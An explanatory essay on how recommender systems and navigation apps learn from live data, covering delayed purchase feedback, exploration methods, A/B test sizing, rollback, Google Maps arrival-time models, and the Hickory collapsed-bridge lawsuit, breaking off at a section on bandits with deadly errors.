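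ByteDance was much less worried about losing data than about using it late. Monolith backs up its training servers only once a day, so a server that fails loses everything it has learned since the last backup. Liu and colleagues assume that 1,000 servers share the model, that each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, and that the service has 15 million daily users. One server then fails about every ten days, losing a day's feedback from 15,000 users. They judge this acceptable because on average it affects only 0.01% of users a day, and they report almost no loss of quality from backing up so rarely.

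The calculation counts users, not what their feedback contained. It assumes that each lost record has about the same small value, and that the next day's clicks will make up for the loss. That is reasonable for a video feed. If the lost records included the only report of a collapsed bridge, the share of data lost would be just as small, but the map would stay wrong.

### What newer systems do differently

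Some companies have shortened the last step further. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a system that sends changed embeddings to the serving model in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes. Models have also grown. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that copying a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes more than four hours, while a delay of five minutes is enough to make predictions measurably worse. The paper proposes updating the model on the serving machines themselves.

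Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, sends out new model weights every ten minutes. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) also gives a median delay of 45 minutes between a listener's action and a live model that has learned from it. Much of this delay is deliberate, because the system waits at least 15 minutes to collect the plays, skips and likes from one listening session. A skip is easier to interpret alongside the songs around it.

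The Yandex engineers prepare training data more carefully than the Monolith paper describes. For each recommendation, the system records how far the listener's history extended at the time, and it rebuilds that history for training. Otherwise the model might learn to predict a play from a history that already contained it. The pipeline also filters out bots, and it drops listening that came from experimental models so that the main model doesn't train on the results of those experiments. Several candidate models can learn from the same events at once, so a new design is up to date when its test begins.

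SONA replaced more than 15 programs that proposed songs, along with the models that ranked them. In an A/B test on smart speakers, it raised the number of active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the whole redesign, so they don't show how much of the gain came from online training.

In other systems, the model that evaluates recommendations also learns from live data. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. One model generates candidate ads, a reward model estimates how much engagement and money each would bring, and both train on the same data. This keeps the reward model up to date, but a fault in the data could distort both the candidate ads and the estimates of their value.

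### Purchases that arrive late

A click usually comes within seconds, but shops and advertisers care more about purchases. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, points out that purchases can come up to a month after the ad. A recent click with no purchase is therefore ambiguous training data, because the person may buy later or never.

The obvious solution is to wait before training on each displayed item, and *CS3* (2026) describes a current system that does this for a set period. But a long wait makes the model stale, and a short one labels future buyers as people who weren't interested. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Among ad clicks that led to a sale, immediate purchases made up only 40% of the money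 shoppers spent within seven days. A little over 60% was spent within one day, and the rest over the remainder of the week.

Chapelle's alternative is to estimate the delay along with the chance of a purchase. Let $p$ be the probability that a click eventually leads to a purchase. Among eventual buyers, assume that the share who still haven't bought after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $1/\lambda$ is the average delay. Both $p$ and $\lambda$ can depend on the user and the ad. The probability of seeing no purchase by time $t$ is then

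$$P(\text{no purchase by } t) = (1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The first term covers people who will never buy and the second covers those who haven't bought yet. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who hasn't bought by time $t$ still will:

$$P(\text{will buy} \mid \text{no purchase by } t) = \frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, after an average of two days. If an hour has passed since a click without a purchase, the chance that the person will still buy is 9.8%, so the lack of a purchase is very weak evidence that they won't. That chance falls to 6.3% after a day and 0.3% after a week, by which time the system can safely treat the person as a non-buyer.

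The weak point of Chapelle's model is that it assumes the shape of the delay. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) argue that real delays often follow a periodic pattern and differ from one case to another. Their model learns the shape from the data, and it predicted purchases better than Chapelle's on a real dataset.

Another method, described in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, avoids waiting by recording every click as a negative immediately and adding a positive copy if a purchase follows. If 100 out of 1,000 clicks lead to purchases, the log will contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. The share of positives is then $b = 100/1{,}100$, or 9.1%, while the true rate is 10%. Since every click contributes exactly one negative, the ratio of positives to negatives, $b/(1-b)$,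 equals the true rate.

In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), Twitter's engineers tried a training method that corrects for such false negatives. The method scored 11.47 with no waiting, on a measure where higher is better. Ordinary training scored 11.21 with a nine-hour wait but only 8.02 with a one-hour wait, so in this test wrong labels did much more damage than stale ones.

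Later work has refined the repair. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each late purchase would have changed the model's parameters and applies that change without retraining the whole model. Li and colleagues' system predicts the final amount from the amount spent so far, and when the seven days are up, it also tries to make the model unlearn the partial totals. Even without these repairs, a model that updated with each purchase beat one that waited a week for complete totals and updated daily, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055. The slower model both waited longer and updated less often, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two lowered its AUC.

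### Giving new items a chance

Better labels don't improve the click estimate for an item that users never see. A recommender that always shows the video with the highest estimated click rate may never show a new one, and then it gets no data to correct its estimate for that video. Monolith's design makes this problem harder, because a video must appear a certain number of times before it gets its own embedding.

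Even with a short trial, a recommender can miss a better video. Suppose the best established video has a click rate of 10% and a new one would get 12%. If the system shows the new video ten times, there is a 28% chance that nobody clicks ($0.88^{10}$). Its estimated click rate would then be zero, and a system that always picks the video with the highest estimate would never show it again.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest way to keep trying. The operator picks a small number $\varepsilon$, say 2%, and for every request the system does the following:

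1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, it shows the item with the highest estimated click rate.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, it shows an item chosen at random.
3. It records whether the user clicked and updates that item's estimate.

With a million requests a day and 1,000 videos to choose from, this rule produces 20,000 random showings, or 20 per video. If the top video gets clicks 10% of the time and a random one 4%, exploration loses about 1,200 of roughly 100,000 clicks a day. Researchers use the term "regret" for the total loss compared with always making the best choice. Epsilon-greedy also gives as many random showings to videos that have already failed hundreds of times as to videos it has no data on.

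Thompson sampling explores where there is still something to learn. It keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, usually in the form of a beta distribution. An item with $c$ clicks and $m$ showings without a click has the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+c,\; 1+m),$$

which is wide when there is little data and narrows as data comes in. For each request, the system draws one random click rate from every item's distribution, shows the item with the highest draw, and updates that item's distribution with the result.

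The new video with no clicks in ten showings might compete with an established one that has 100 clicks in 1,000 showings. The established video's draws stay close to 10%. The new video's distribution is Beta(1, 11), so the chance that its draw exceeds 10% is $0.9^{11}$, or 31%. The system therefore still shows it in nearly a third of requests, so a good video can recover from an unlucky start. After 50 showings without a click, the chance drops to about 0.5%, and the system almost never shows it.

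Before a video is first shown, the formula treats every click rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is far too optimistic. With hundreds of new videos, one of them would almost always have the highest draw, and users would see little besides new videos. An operator would do better to base the starting estimate on how earlier videos performed when they were new. It can also improve that estimate by using an item's content. SONA derives codes for each track from its audio, its description and listening patterns, so the model can apply what it has learned about similar songs to a new one.

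Late purchases complicate exploration too. If the system counts every click without a purchase as a failure, new items look worse than old ones only because their buyers haven't had time to buy. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) adapts exploration methods to this problem, starting from Chapelle's model of delay. Gigli and Stella (2024) note that contacts and sales can come several weeks after a first click, and that the system receives no signal when someone decides not to buy.

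### How many users a test needs

Exploration compares items within one system, whereas companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of the system. The hard part is usually telling a real improvement from luck.

Suppose each version has $n$ users and the metric varies between users with variance $\sigma^2$. Chance alone will then make the two averages differ by a typical amount, the standard error, of

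$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good versions would differ by that much only 5% of the time. They usually also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. For that, $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, solve for $n$ and round up:

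$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose 5.00% of users click on a recommendation, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5.05%. If each user counts once, as having clicked or not, the variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ and

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.0475}{0.0005^2} \approx 3{,}040{,}000.$$

The test needs about 3 million users in each group. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a rise ten times as large, to 5.50%, would take only about 30,000. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in retention near 50% would take 4 million users per group by the same formula, twice Netflix's estimate of 2 million. With 2 million, the test would miss a real difference of that size about half the time.

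Kohavi and colleagues criticise an article that presented a test of two web pages as a success. On one page, 3 of 82 visitors took the intended action, and on the other, 12 of 75 did. The article reported a statistically significant increase of 337%. But to detect even a 10% improvement, which Kohavi and colleagues consider large for a single change, the test would have needed more than 41,000 visitors per page. With about 80, its chance of detecting such an improvement was 3%. Significant results from tests this weak usually exaggerate the effect and can even get its direction wrong.

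### Most ideas fail

Large companies have enough users to run proper tests, and most of the ideas they test don't improve the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of the success rate, which was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These figures are rough, because the companies count in different ways and some of the estimates date from before 2010.

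Some failed ideas do harm. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites a Microsoft breakdown in which about a third of ideas improved things, a third had no effect and a third made things worse.

Some apparent successes are failures too. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. At 80% power, its tests detect 80 of them. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5% will look like significant improvements by luck, which adds about 22. More than a fifth of the apparent improvements therefore don't help. Kohavi and colleagues recommend that companies repeat tests with surprising results.

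The largest companies start more than 100 experimental versions every working day, according to Kohavi and colleagues. If only one in ten succeeds, about 90 fail each day. This is tolerable for a feed or a shop because a failed version gives some users a slightly worse page for a few weeks, until engineers switch it off. Making 90 failed changes a day to a car's brakes would be unacceptable, even if another ten improved them.

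### Gradual release and rollback

A new version can also contain bugs, so engineers commonly release it to about 1% of users first and expand in steps. This helps mainly by limiting the harm done while engineers respond to a problem. Suppose a bug in the invented feed, which makes a million recommendations a day, doubles the share of bad ones from 5% to 10%. At 1% of traffic, the new version makes about 417 recommendations in an hour. Some 42 would be bad instead of the usual 21, which is enough to raise an alarm. A full release would provide the same evidence in 36 seconds, after the same number of bad recommendations. But if engineers then need an hour to respond, the full release would make about 2,080 extra bad recommendations in that time, compared with 21 for the small one.

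The small release can reveal only large problems. In a service with 100 million users, 1% is a million people, too few to reliably detect a drop in click rate from 5.00% to 4.95%. To detect drops this small, the operator needs a larger test, and it learns the most from a given number of users when half of them get each version.

During both stages, engineers watch guardrail metrics, such as crashes, loading time, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, which a change must not worsen even if it improves its target. A change to the ads on Bing once increased revenue by 12%, enough to trigger an alert that usually indicates a bug. Engineers couldn't judge the change by revenue alone, because ads that annoy people can also increase a search engine's revenue. Kohavi, Tang and Xu stress in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their handbook on such tests, that the measures of user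 experience did not get significantly worse.

A guardrail protects only against harms that someone thought to measure and that happen often enough for the test to detect. If 0.10% of users normally experience a crash, detecting a rise to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million users per group. Detecting the same 10% relative increase in a 5% click rate takes about 30,000 per group.

When a guardrail fails, engineers roll back the change. For ordinary software, they may only need to send requests to the old version again. A model in online training is harder to restore because it has been learning from the faulty version's results. The operator needs a copy saved before the fault, such as Monolith's daily backup, and loses whatever the model has learned since that copy was saved. The operator also has to keep the faulty version's data out of later training, perhaps with a filter like the one Yandex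 uses for experimental models, so that the restored model doesn't learn from it again.

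## How navigation apps correct traffic speeds, arrival times and maps

Operators of video feeds can end most of the harm from a bad version by switching it off, but operators of navigation apps also have to keep up with road changes they don't control. They use data from phones on the road to update traffic speeds within minutes, and data from finished trips to improve arrival time forecasts over weeks. Map corrections depend heavily on people noticing and reporting errors, and can take anywhere from a day to several years.

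### Traffic speeds

Software turns probe data into traffic speeds by matching phone traces to short pieces of road, called segments, and averaging the speeds on each one. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with segments 50 to 100 metres long on average, which takes a new average every two minutes.

The average speed is more accurate when more phones contribute to it. On a motorway where speeds differ by about 10 km/h from car to car, the average from 50 phones in two minutes is typically within $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ km/h of the true figure. On a country lane where one phone passes each hour, about 29 of every 30 two-minute windows contain no data, so the app has to use past speeds or a simpler estimate.

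An average speed can be misleading even when it is based on plenty of data. Where a motorway exit backs up, some cars crawl towards the ramp while others pass at full speed, and the average matches neither group. Google's engineers therefore use a separate speed for each turn at such places.

A wrong traffic speed usually delays a driver by a few minutes at most, and the error doesn't last. If a delivery van stops and makes a clear street look slow, the app corrects the speed using data from the next few cars that drive along it.

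### Arrival times

To forecast a trip, Google's app combines live speeds with past speeds for the same time of the week, because traffic may change in the half hour it can take a driver to reach the far end of the route. Google gives the example of the 280 freeway in California, where cars might typically travel at 65 mph between six and seven in the morning but at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. The actual times of finished trips are the training labels.

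The system that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues built for Google Maps is a graph neural network, a model that works on a network of connected points. Google's engineers first group road segments into "supersegments", sequences of about 20 connected segments along commonly driven routes. Each segment becomes a point in the network, linked to the next. The model receives the segment's length, road type, speeds over the last 34 minutes, and usual speeds around that time of the week, averaged over 17 weeks. It then repeatedly updates the numbers that describe each segment, using those for the neighbouring segments and the supersegment as a whole. This means a queue at one end of the supersegment can raise the predicted travel time before the cars further back have slowed down.

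The output is the time a car will need to drive the whole supersegment if it enters now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. To forecast a trip, the app chains these predictions together. Imagine a route made up of two supersegments, the first of which takes 8 minutes. If the second takes 5 minutes for a car that enters now and 7 minutes for a car that enters in 10 minutes, the app estimates the time for a car that enters in 8 minutes as

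$$5 + \tfrac{8}{10}(7-5) = 6.6 \text{ minutes}.$$

The forecast for the trip is 14.6 minutes, compared with 13 based on current conditions alone. The app looks up stored predictions instead of running the model for every request. The engineers found no measurable loss of accuracy as long as they refreshed the predictions at least every two minutes.

Some of the labels are misleading, for instance because a driver stopped for petrol. To limit their influence, the engineers trained the model with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but lets large ones grow only in proportion. For an error of $e$ seconds and a threshold $\delta$, which they set at 400, it is

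$$\mathcal{L}_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta,\\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A drive that takes 4,000 seconds longer than predicted then adds 1.5 million to the total instead of 8 million. This makes sense for arrival times, because a few extreme trips would otherwise distort the forecast for everyone else. An engineer looking for dangerous roads would instead want to examine the extreme trips first.

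Google reported its results as cuts in "negative ETA outcomes", meaning trips on which the forecast missed the actual time by more than some threshold. Neither the paper nor Google's public account gives that threshold in minutes. The new system produced over 40% fewer of these outcomes than the previous one in cities such as Sydney. Google says its forecasts were already accurate for over 97% of trips. If 3% of a city's forecasts were bad, a 40% cut would reduce that to 1.8%, which would help a delivery company but which most drivers would hardly notice.

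The paper's New York figures give a better idea of where the gain came from. They are root mean squared errors in seconds, so lower is better.

| Method | One supersegment, entering now | One supersegment, entering in an hour | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live speeds only | 42.3 | 69.6 | 130.1 |
| Past speeds only | 48.0 | 51.8 | 154.8 |
| Neural network that ignores how segments connect | 37.3 | 46.7 | 119.8 |
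| Graph neural network | 36.8 | 46.6 | 118.6 |

Live speeds predict current conditions better than past speeds do, but past speeds are better for predicting conditions an hour ahead. A neural network that combined them was more accurate than either alone, even without data on which road segments were connected. Adding the connections improved the whole-trip figure by only about one second. The whole-trip comparison also gives the two neural networks an advantage because, unlike the simpler methods, they had fallback models for segments with missing data. The 40% figure uses a different baseline, an older system that treated each segment separately, so it can't be credited to the graph alone.

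The model's training data for Los Angeles contained 661 million drives over about 16,000 supersegments, or roughly 41,000 drives per supersegment. Google had defined about 1 million supersegments worldwide, which covered most freeways, main roads and some popular short cuts. It used simpler models for quieter streets, treating each segment on its own.

The engineers used traffic data from January 2020 to train the model they tested, shortly before the pandemic made much of that data useless. According to Google, worldwide traffic fell by as much as half when lockdowns began, and the company responded by prioritizing traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks. Google has since used machine learning to choose routes as well. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from the routes they took, and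 reported that route quality improved by 16% to 24%.

### Reports and map edits

Phones can show that cars have stopped, but not whether the cause is a crash, a flood or a parade, so operators rely on people to report it. Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, lets drivers report hazards with a few taps and asks those who pass later whether the hazard is still there. In the data it shares with city governments, Waze gives each report a reliability score based on the reporter's experience with the app and other drivers' responses. Reports last longer if other drivers confirm them and expire if nobody does. Google Maps also asks passing drivers to confirm incidents.

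Asking passing users works much better on busy roads. If one in 50 answers and the operator wants three answers, 150 users have to pass. That takes six minutes on a motorway with 1,500 users an hour, but 50 days on a lane with three users a day, by which time a temporary alert would probably have expired.

Permanent changes to the map go through a slower process. Waze relies on volunteer editors, whose rank determines which roads they may change. Google Maps has a "Suggest an edit" button, and Google reviews the suggestions before publishing them. Google also takes data on speed limits, tolls and restricted roads from local governments.

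Google has good reasons to check what users send. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) notes that the company probably receives a huge number of suggestions and that some are malicious, such as false edits that businesses make to harm competitors. Google says it blocked more than 70 million risky edits to places in 2024, or about 190,000 a day. If it accepted every reported closure, a prankster could divert traffic from a main road or send an ambulance on a longer route.

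Slow or mistaken reviews can also delay an ambulance. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* reports that residents of Wingate, North Carolina, had repeatedly tried to get Google to stop directing people up a private dead-end road. One resident said an ambulance kept driving into the dead end until neighbours led it round. The station's reporter confirmed that the app still sent drivers that way.

### When directions change the traffic

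When drivers follow the app's directions, they change the traffic speeds it measures next. For example, suppose a jammed main road takes 9 minutes and a side street takes 4. The app starts sending 25 cars a minute down the side street, but the junction at its end lets out only 10, so the queue grows by 15 cars a minute. After four minutes the queue contains 60 cars, and a driver who joins it waits 6 minutes, which brings the side street's total to 10 minutes. If the app is slow to detect the queue, it will keep sending cars down the side street after it has stopped being the faster route.

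Giving drivers more information can make journeys slower, even when the information is accurate. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. The name refers to the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen everybody's journey. In the informational version, journeys can lengthen when drivers learn about a road that already exists.

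A small example shows how it happens. Every morning 3,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road and ends on a highway, and the southern route starts on a highway and ends on a narrow road. Each highway takes 35 minutes however many cars use it. Each narrow road takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ cars use it. The drivers split evenly, and each needs

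$$\frac{1{,}500}{100} + 35 = 50 \text{ minutes}.$$

A little-known lane takes 2 minutes and connects the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to hear of it can use both narrow roads and skip both highways, which takes $15 + 2 + 15 = 32$ minutes. Now suppose an app tells $m$ drivers about the lane, and the rest keep splitting evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries $1{,}500 + m/2$ cars, so the travel times are

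$$T_{\text{informed}} = 32 + \frac{m}{100}, \qquad T_{\text{uninformed}} = 50 + \frac{m}{200}.$$

When 1,800 drivers know about the lane, their journey takes 50 minutes, the same as before the app existed, while those who don't know about it need 59. When all 3,000 know, they all take the lane, and the journey takes $30 + 2 + 30 = 62$ minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because either of the old routes would now take 65. The average journey becomes longer than it was before the app once more than 600 drivers know about the lane.

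Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that, for drivers with the same start and destination, extra information can never make those who receive it worse off in road networks of a certain simple shape. In any other network, it can hurt them under some combination of travel times. The result doesn't establish how often the paradox occurs in real cities, but it does mean that an operator can't tell from accurate forecasts alone whether its app is helping. In the example, the app could correctly predict 62 minutes for every driver and log no errors. To discover the loss, the operator would have to compare the whole city's travel times with and without the advice about the lane. An ordinary A/B test would mislead the operator, because drivers who knew about the lane would always arrive sooner than those who didn't.

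### False signals

The operator also has to assume that each phone represents a vehicle in traffic. In early 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart through the city with 99 second-hand phones in it, all running Google Maps. Nearly empty streets turned from green to red on the map as he walked along them. Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, but could not yet identify wagons.

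In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can create fake congestion on Waze without real phones, by using software to simulate cars. They proposed a defence in which phones that are physically close confirm each other's presence. A group of simulated cars would then stand out because no real phone has ever been near them.

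False traffic of this kind is a nuisance, but it does limited damage because someone has to keep faking it. When the cart leaves, data from the next real cars turns the street green on the map again.

### The bridge in Hickory

Map errors can last much longer. In 2013 a private bridge over Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina, collapsed, and nobody repaired it. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home through a neighbourhood he didn't know. His Jeep went off the road where the bridge had been and fell about 20 feet into the creek, and he drowned.

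*Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, describes the lawsuit that the man's family filed on 19 September 2023. They allege that Google Maps directed him over the bridge and that several people had warned the company about the collapse in the years before his death. Their main evidence is a set of emails showing that a Hickory resident reported the collapse through "Suggest an edit" in September 2020, and that Google confirmed that November that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family also claims that Google then did nothing, and that the app still sent drivers over the bridge in April 2023, six months after the death.

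The emails are good evidence that a warning reached Google, but they don't establish that anyone there read it. The family also still had to prove that Paxson was following the app that night, which they stated in the suit only as a belief. The wording of the warning may have mattered too. In the message reproduced in *Google Maps Lawsuit Alleges Inaccurate Map Killed Philip Paxson*, the resident said that the bridge had washed away, but her stated worry was that emergency vehicles would lose "precious time" by having to turn back. A hurried reviewer could have taken this for a complaint about delays.

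Google's spokesman José Castañeda expressed "the deepest sympathies for the Paxson family" and said the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. Two days after the filing, a reporter from the news site SFGATE checked the app and found that it still routed drivers across the creek. According to the account republished by Hiru News, the route appeared to be fixed by five o'clock that afternoon. Google didn't answer SFGATE's questions about why the map had still shown the road as open or what had happened to the earlier reports.

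Other people were responsible for the road itself. State troopers said they found no barriers or warning signs there. The State Patrol said that no local or state body maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved. Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*, citing *The Charlotte Observer*, adds that according to the Highway Patrol there had been barriers, but someone had removed them because of vandalism. The family is also suing two companies and a man, claiming that they owned or controlled the bridge or the land. Private ownership may also help explain the map error, since a local government that doesn't maintain a bridge is less likely to send Google data about it.

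Techdirt doubts that Google will be liable. It argues that drivers have a duty to watch the road, and that the first warning arrived during the pandemic, when Google may have had fewer people available to check it. It still calls the failure to correct the map after the death "pretty bad". McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note on the case, explains that a jury would have to decide whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it. North Carolina recognises contributory negligence, a defence that can defeat a claim if the victim was even slightly careless. Press coverage of the case dates mainly from the week of the filing and gives no outcome.

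*If Google told you to jump off a cliff, would you?* (Weintraub, 2010) describes an earlier case in which a Utah woman sued Google after a car hit her on a highway without pavements, where its walking directions had sent her. A Utah court dismissed her claim against the company in 2011, ruling that it owed her no duty. But nobody had told Google about that specific danger beforehand, whereas the Hickory residents say they had reported theirs.

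OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world made by volunteers, contained the same error, which suggests that a large company's neglect was not the whole cause. According to *Google sued over collapsed bridge death*, a post on the project's forum, nobody had edited the road since volunteers imported it from government data years before, and no user had left a note about it. An automatic check had flagged a road crossing a stream without a bridge, but nobody had followed it up. The mapper who wrote the post doubts that doing so would have helped, because trees hide the gap in some aerial photographs and it is ambiguous in others. On the day the local newspaper reported the crash, a new user made a first edit to remove the bridge, and another mapper soon added barriers to stop anyone from restoring the road by mistake.

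Both maps could therefore have been fixed within hours. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had no report of the problem, but if the family is right, Google had one for two years before the crash and didn't act on it.

### Other deaths on the road

In November 2024 three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from a damaged bridge into the Ramganga river. Police said the men had been following a navigation app whose map did not show that floods had carried away part of the bridge. According to the BBC, the police complaint named four engineers from the state's roads department and an unidentified Google Maps official, and Google said it was cooperating with the investigation. As in Hickory, the authorities had to consider both the missing barriers and the map.

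Nobody keeps a complete count of such accidents. The best-known attempt is *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017), which collected news reports of 158 catastrophic incidents associated with navigation devices and apps. In many of them a driver crashed or became stranded, and missing or wrong information about the road, such as its surface, was a recurring factor. These reports help explain how accidents happen but can't give a rate, because journalists cover only some accidents and prefer strange ones, and the study doesn't count trips that ended safely. The number of safe trips must be enormous, since Google says that people drive more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps alone.

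### Why an error on a quiet road lasts

A closed motorway announces itself because thousands of phones suddenly stop crossing it. The same reasoning works on a quiet road, only more slowly. If $\lambda$ phones normally cross a road each day, independently of each other, the chance that an open road records no crossings in $t$ days is

$$P(\text{no crossings}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The chance that an open road would have no crossings falls to one in a thousand after ten minutes if it normally has 1,000 crossings a day, and after about seven months if it normally has one a month. Even seven months is much shorter than the nine years the bridge in Hickory had been down when Paxson died. In its suit, the family similarly faults Google for not noticing that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013.

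If an operator deleted every road that had been silent for long enough, it would remove some open ones. Even if an open road had only a one in a thousand chance of being silent that long, the operator would wrongly delete about 10,000 of 10 million quiet roads. But silence would be a strong check on a reported closure. If half of all reported closures on quiet roads were false, and a reported road that normally had one crossing a month had gone seven months without any, the odds that it was really closed would be about 1,000 to 1. The check requires a reasonable estimate of normal traffic, and inaccurate positions can make a phone appear to cross a bridge that its owner never reached.

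Drivers who stop in time could provide evidence sooner. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a press release from the Paxson family's lawyers, claims that other motorists had narrowly avoided the same accident. They would have stopped at the creek and turned round. An app can easily treat this as a missed turn and calculate another route, and the driver gets home without reporting anything.

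When a report does arrive, it has to compete for a reviewer's attention. Consider a wrong turn restriction at a busy junction, which delays 2,000 drivers a day by one minute and attracts 300 reports. The invented bridge in the cost model at the start had one misdirected driver a month and a crash for every 20 of them, and it might attract two reports. A queue sorted by the number of reports puts the junction far ahead. But the junction costs about 33 hours a day in total. If each crash kills someone with 40 years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, the bridge costs

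$$\frac{0.05 \times 350{,}000}{30} \approx 580 \text{ hours a day}.$$

Sorting by expected harm would reverse the order. Outsiders don't know how Google sorts its queue, so this is only a possible explanation for what happened in Hickory.

The operator can also warn drivers or route them around the reported hazard until someone has checked it, which takes less work than a full review. On a busy road this would encourage prank reports, but the operator can get confirmation there within minutes. On a road that one driver a month uses, a false report would send that driver on a detour of a few minutes.

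## Why trial and error fails when a single error is ruinous

A missing bridge is an obvious danger, so an operator that hears of one can warn drivers before anyone else gets hurt. Trial and error is for cases where nobody knows yet which choices are bad. The learner finds out by making some bad choices, and mathematicians have worked out the minimum number that even a good learner must make. That number is acceptable for a music app but far too high when a single bad choice can kill someone. Most of the theory also assumes that the learner can always try again.

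### How many bad choices a good learner must make

The simplest model of trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. In each round the learner picks one of several options and receives a reward, but it doesn't see what the other options would have paid. Leaving out luck in the individual rewards, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, write the regret after $n$ rounds, or total loss compared with always picking the best option, as

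$$R_n = \sum_i T_i(n)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the learner has picked option $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of option $i$.

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on $T_i(n)$. As Ren and Zhang (2024) restate it in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, when $n$ is large the learner has to pick each inferior option at least about

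$$T_i(n) \approx \frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{KL}(i, \text{best})}$$

times. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence an average result from option $i$ provides that $i$ is not as good as the best option. If two options give similar results, each result provides little evidence and the learner needs more of them.

The limit applies only to learners that do well on every problem of a given kind. A learner that always picks option A has no regret when A is best, but it does terribly otherwise. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives the exact condition, that on every problem the regret must grow more slowly than any power of $n$, even $n^{0.01}$. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011) showed in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* that the limit can fail under a weaker condition, where the learner's average regret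 per round only has to shrink to zero.

The logarithm comes from the risk of dropping a good option too early. The best option may give poor results at first through bad luck. If the learner drops every option that has done poorly after 50 tries, it has some fixed chance of dropping the best one, and the resulting loss grows with each later round. To keep regret low over more rounds, the learner must reduce that chance by trying seemingly poor options more times. The chance of a misleading run falls exponentially with the number of tries, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

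Suppose one option fails 1% of the time and the other 2%. The divergence is

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039.$$

Over a million rounds, $\ln n$ is about 13.8, so the learner has to pick the worse option about 3,500 times. Those picks will produce about 70 failures, 35 more than the better option would have produced. Over a billion rounds, the number of picks rises only to about 5,300. For a company choosing between two ways of recommending songs, learning which is better is well worth so few extra failures.

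The formula describes long runs. Over 1,000 rounds it would require about 1,800 picks, which is impossible. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows when the formula becomes accurate for one standard algorithm. The gap between the options, divided by the typical noise in a reward, has to be much larger than $\sqrt{K \ln n / n}$, where $K$ is the number of options and $n$ is the number of rounds. In the example this ratio is about 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.12 at 1,000 rounds but well above the threshold of 0.005 at a million.

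### The same test with deaths instead of skipped songs

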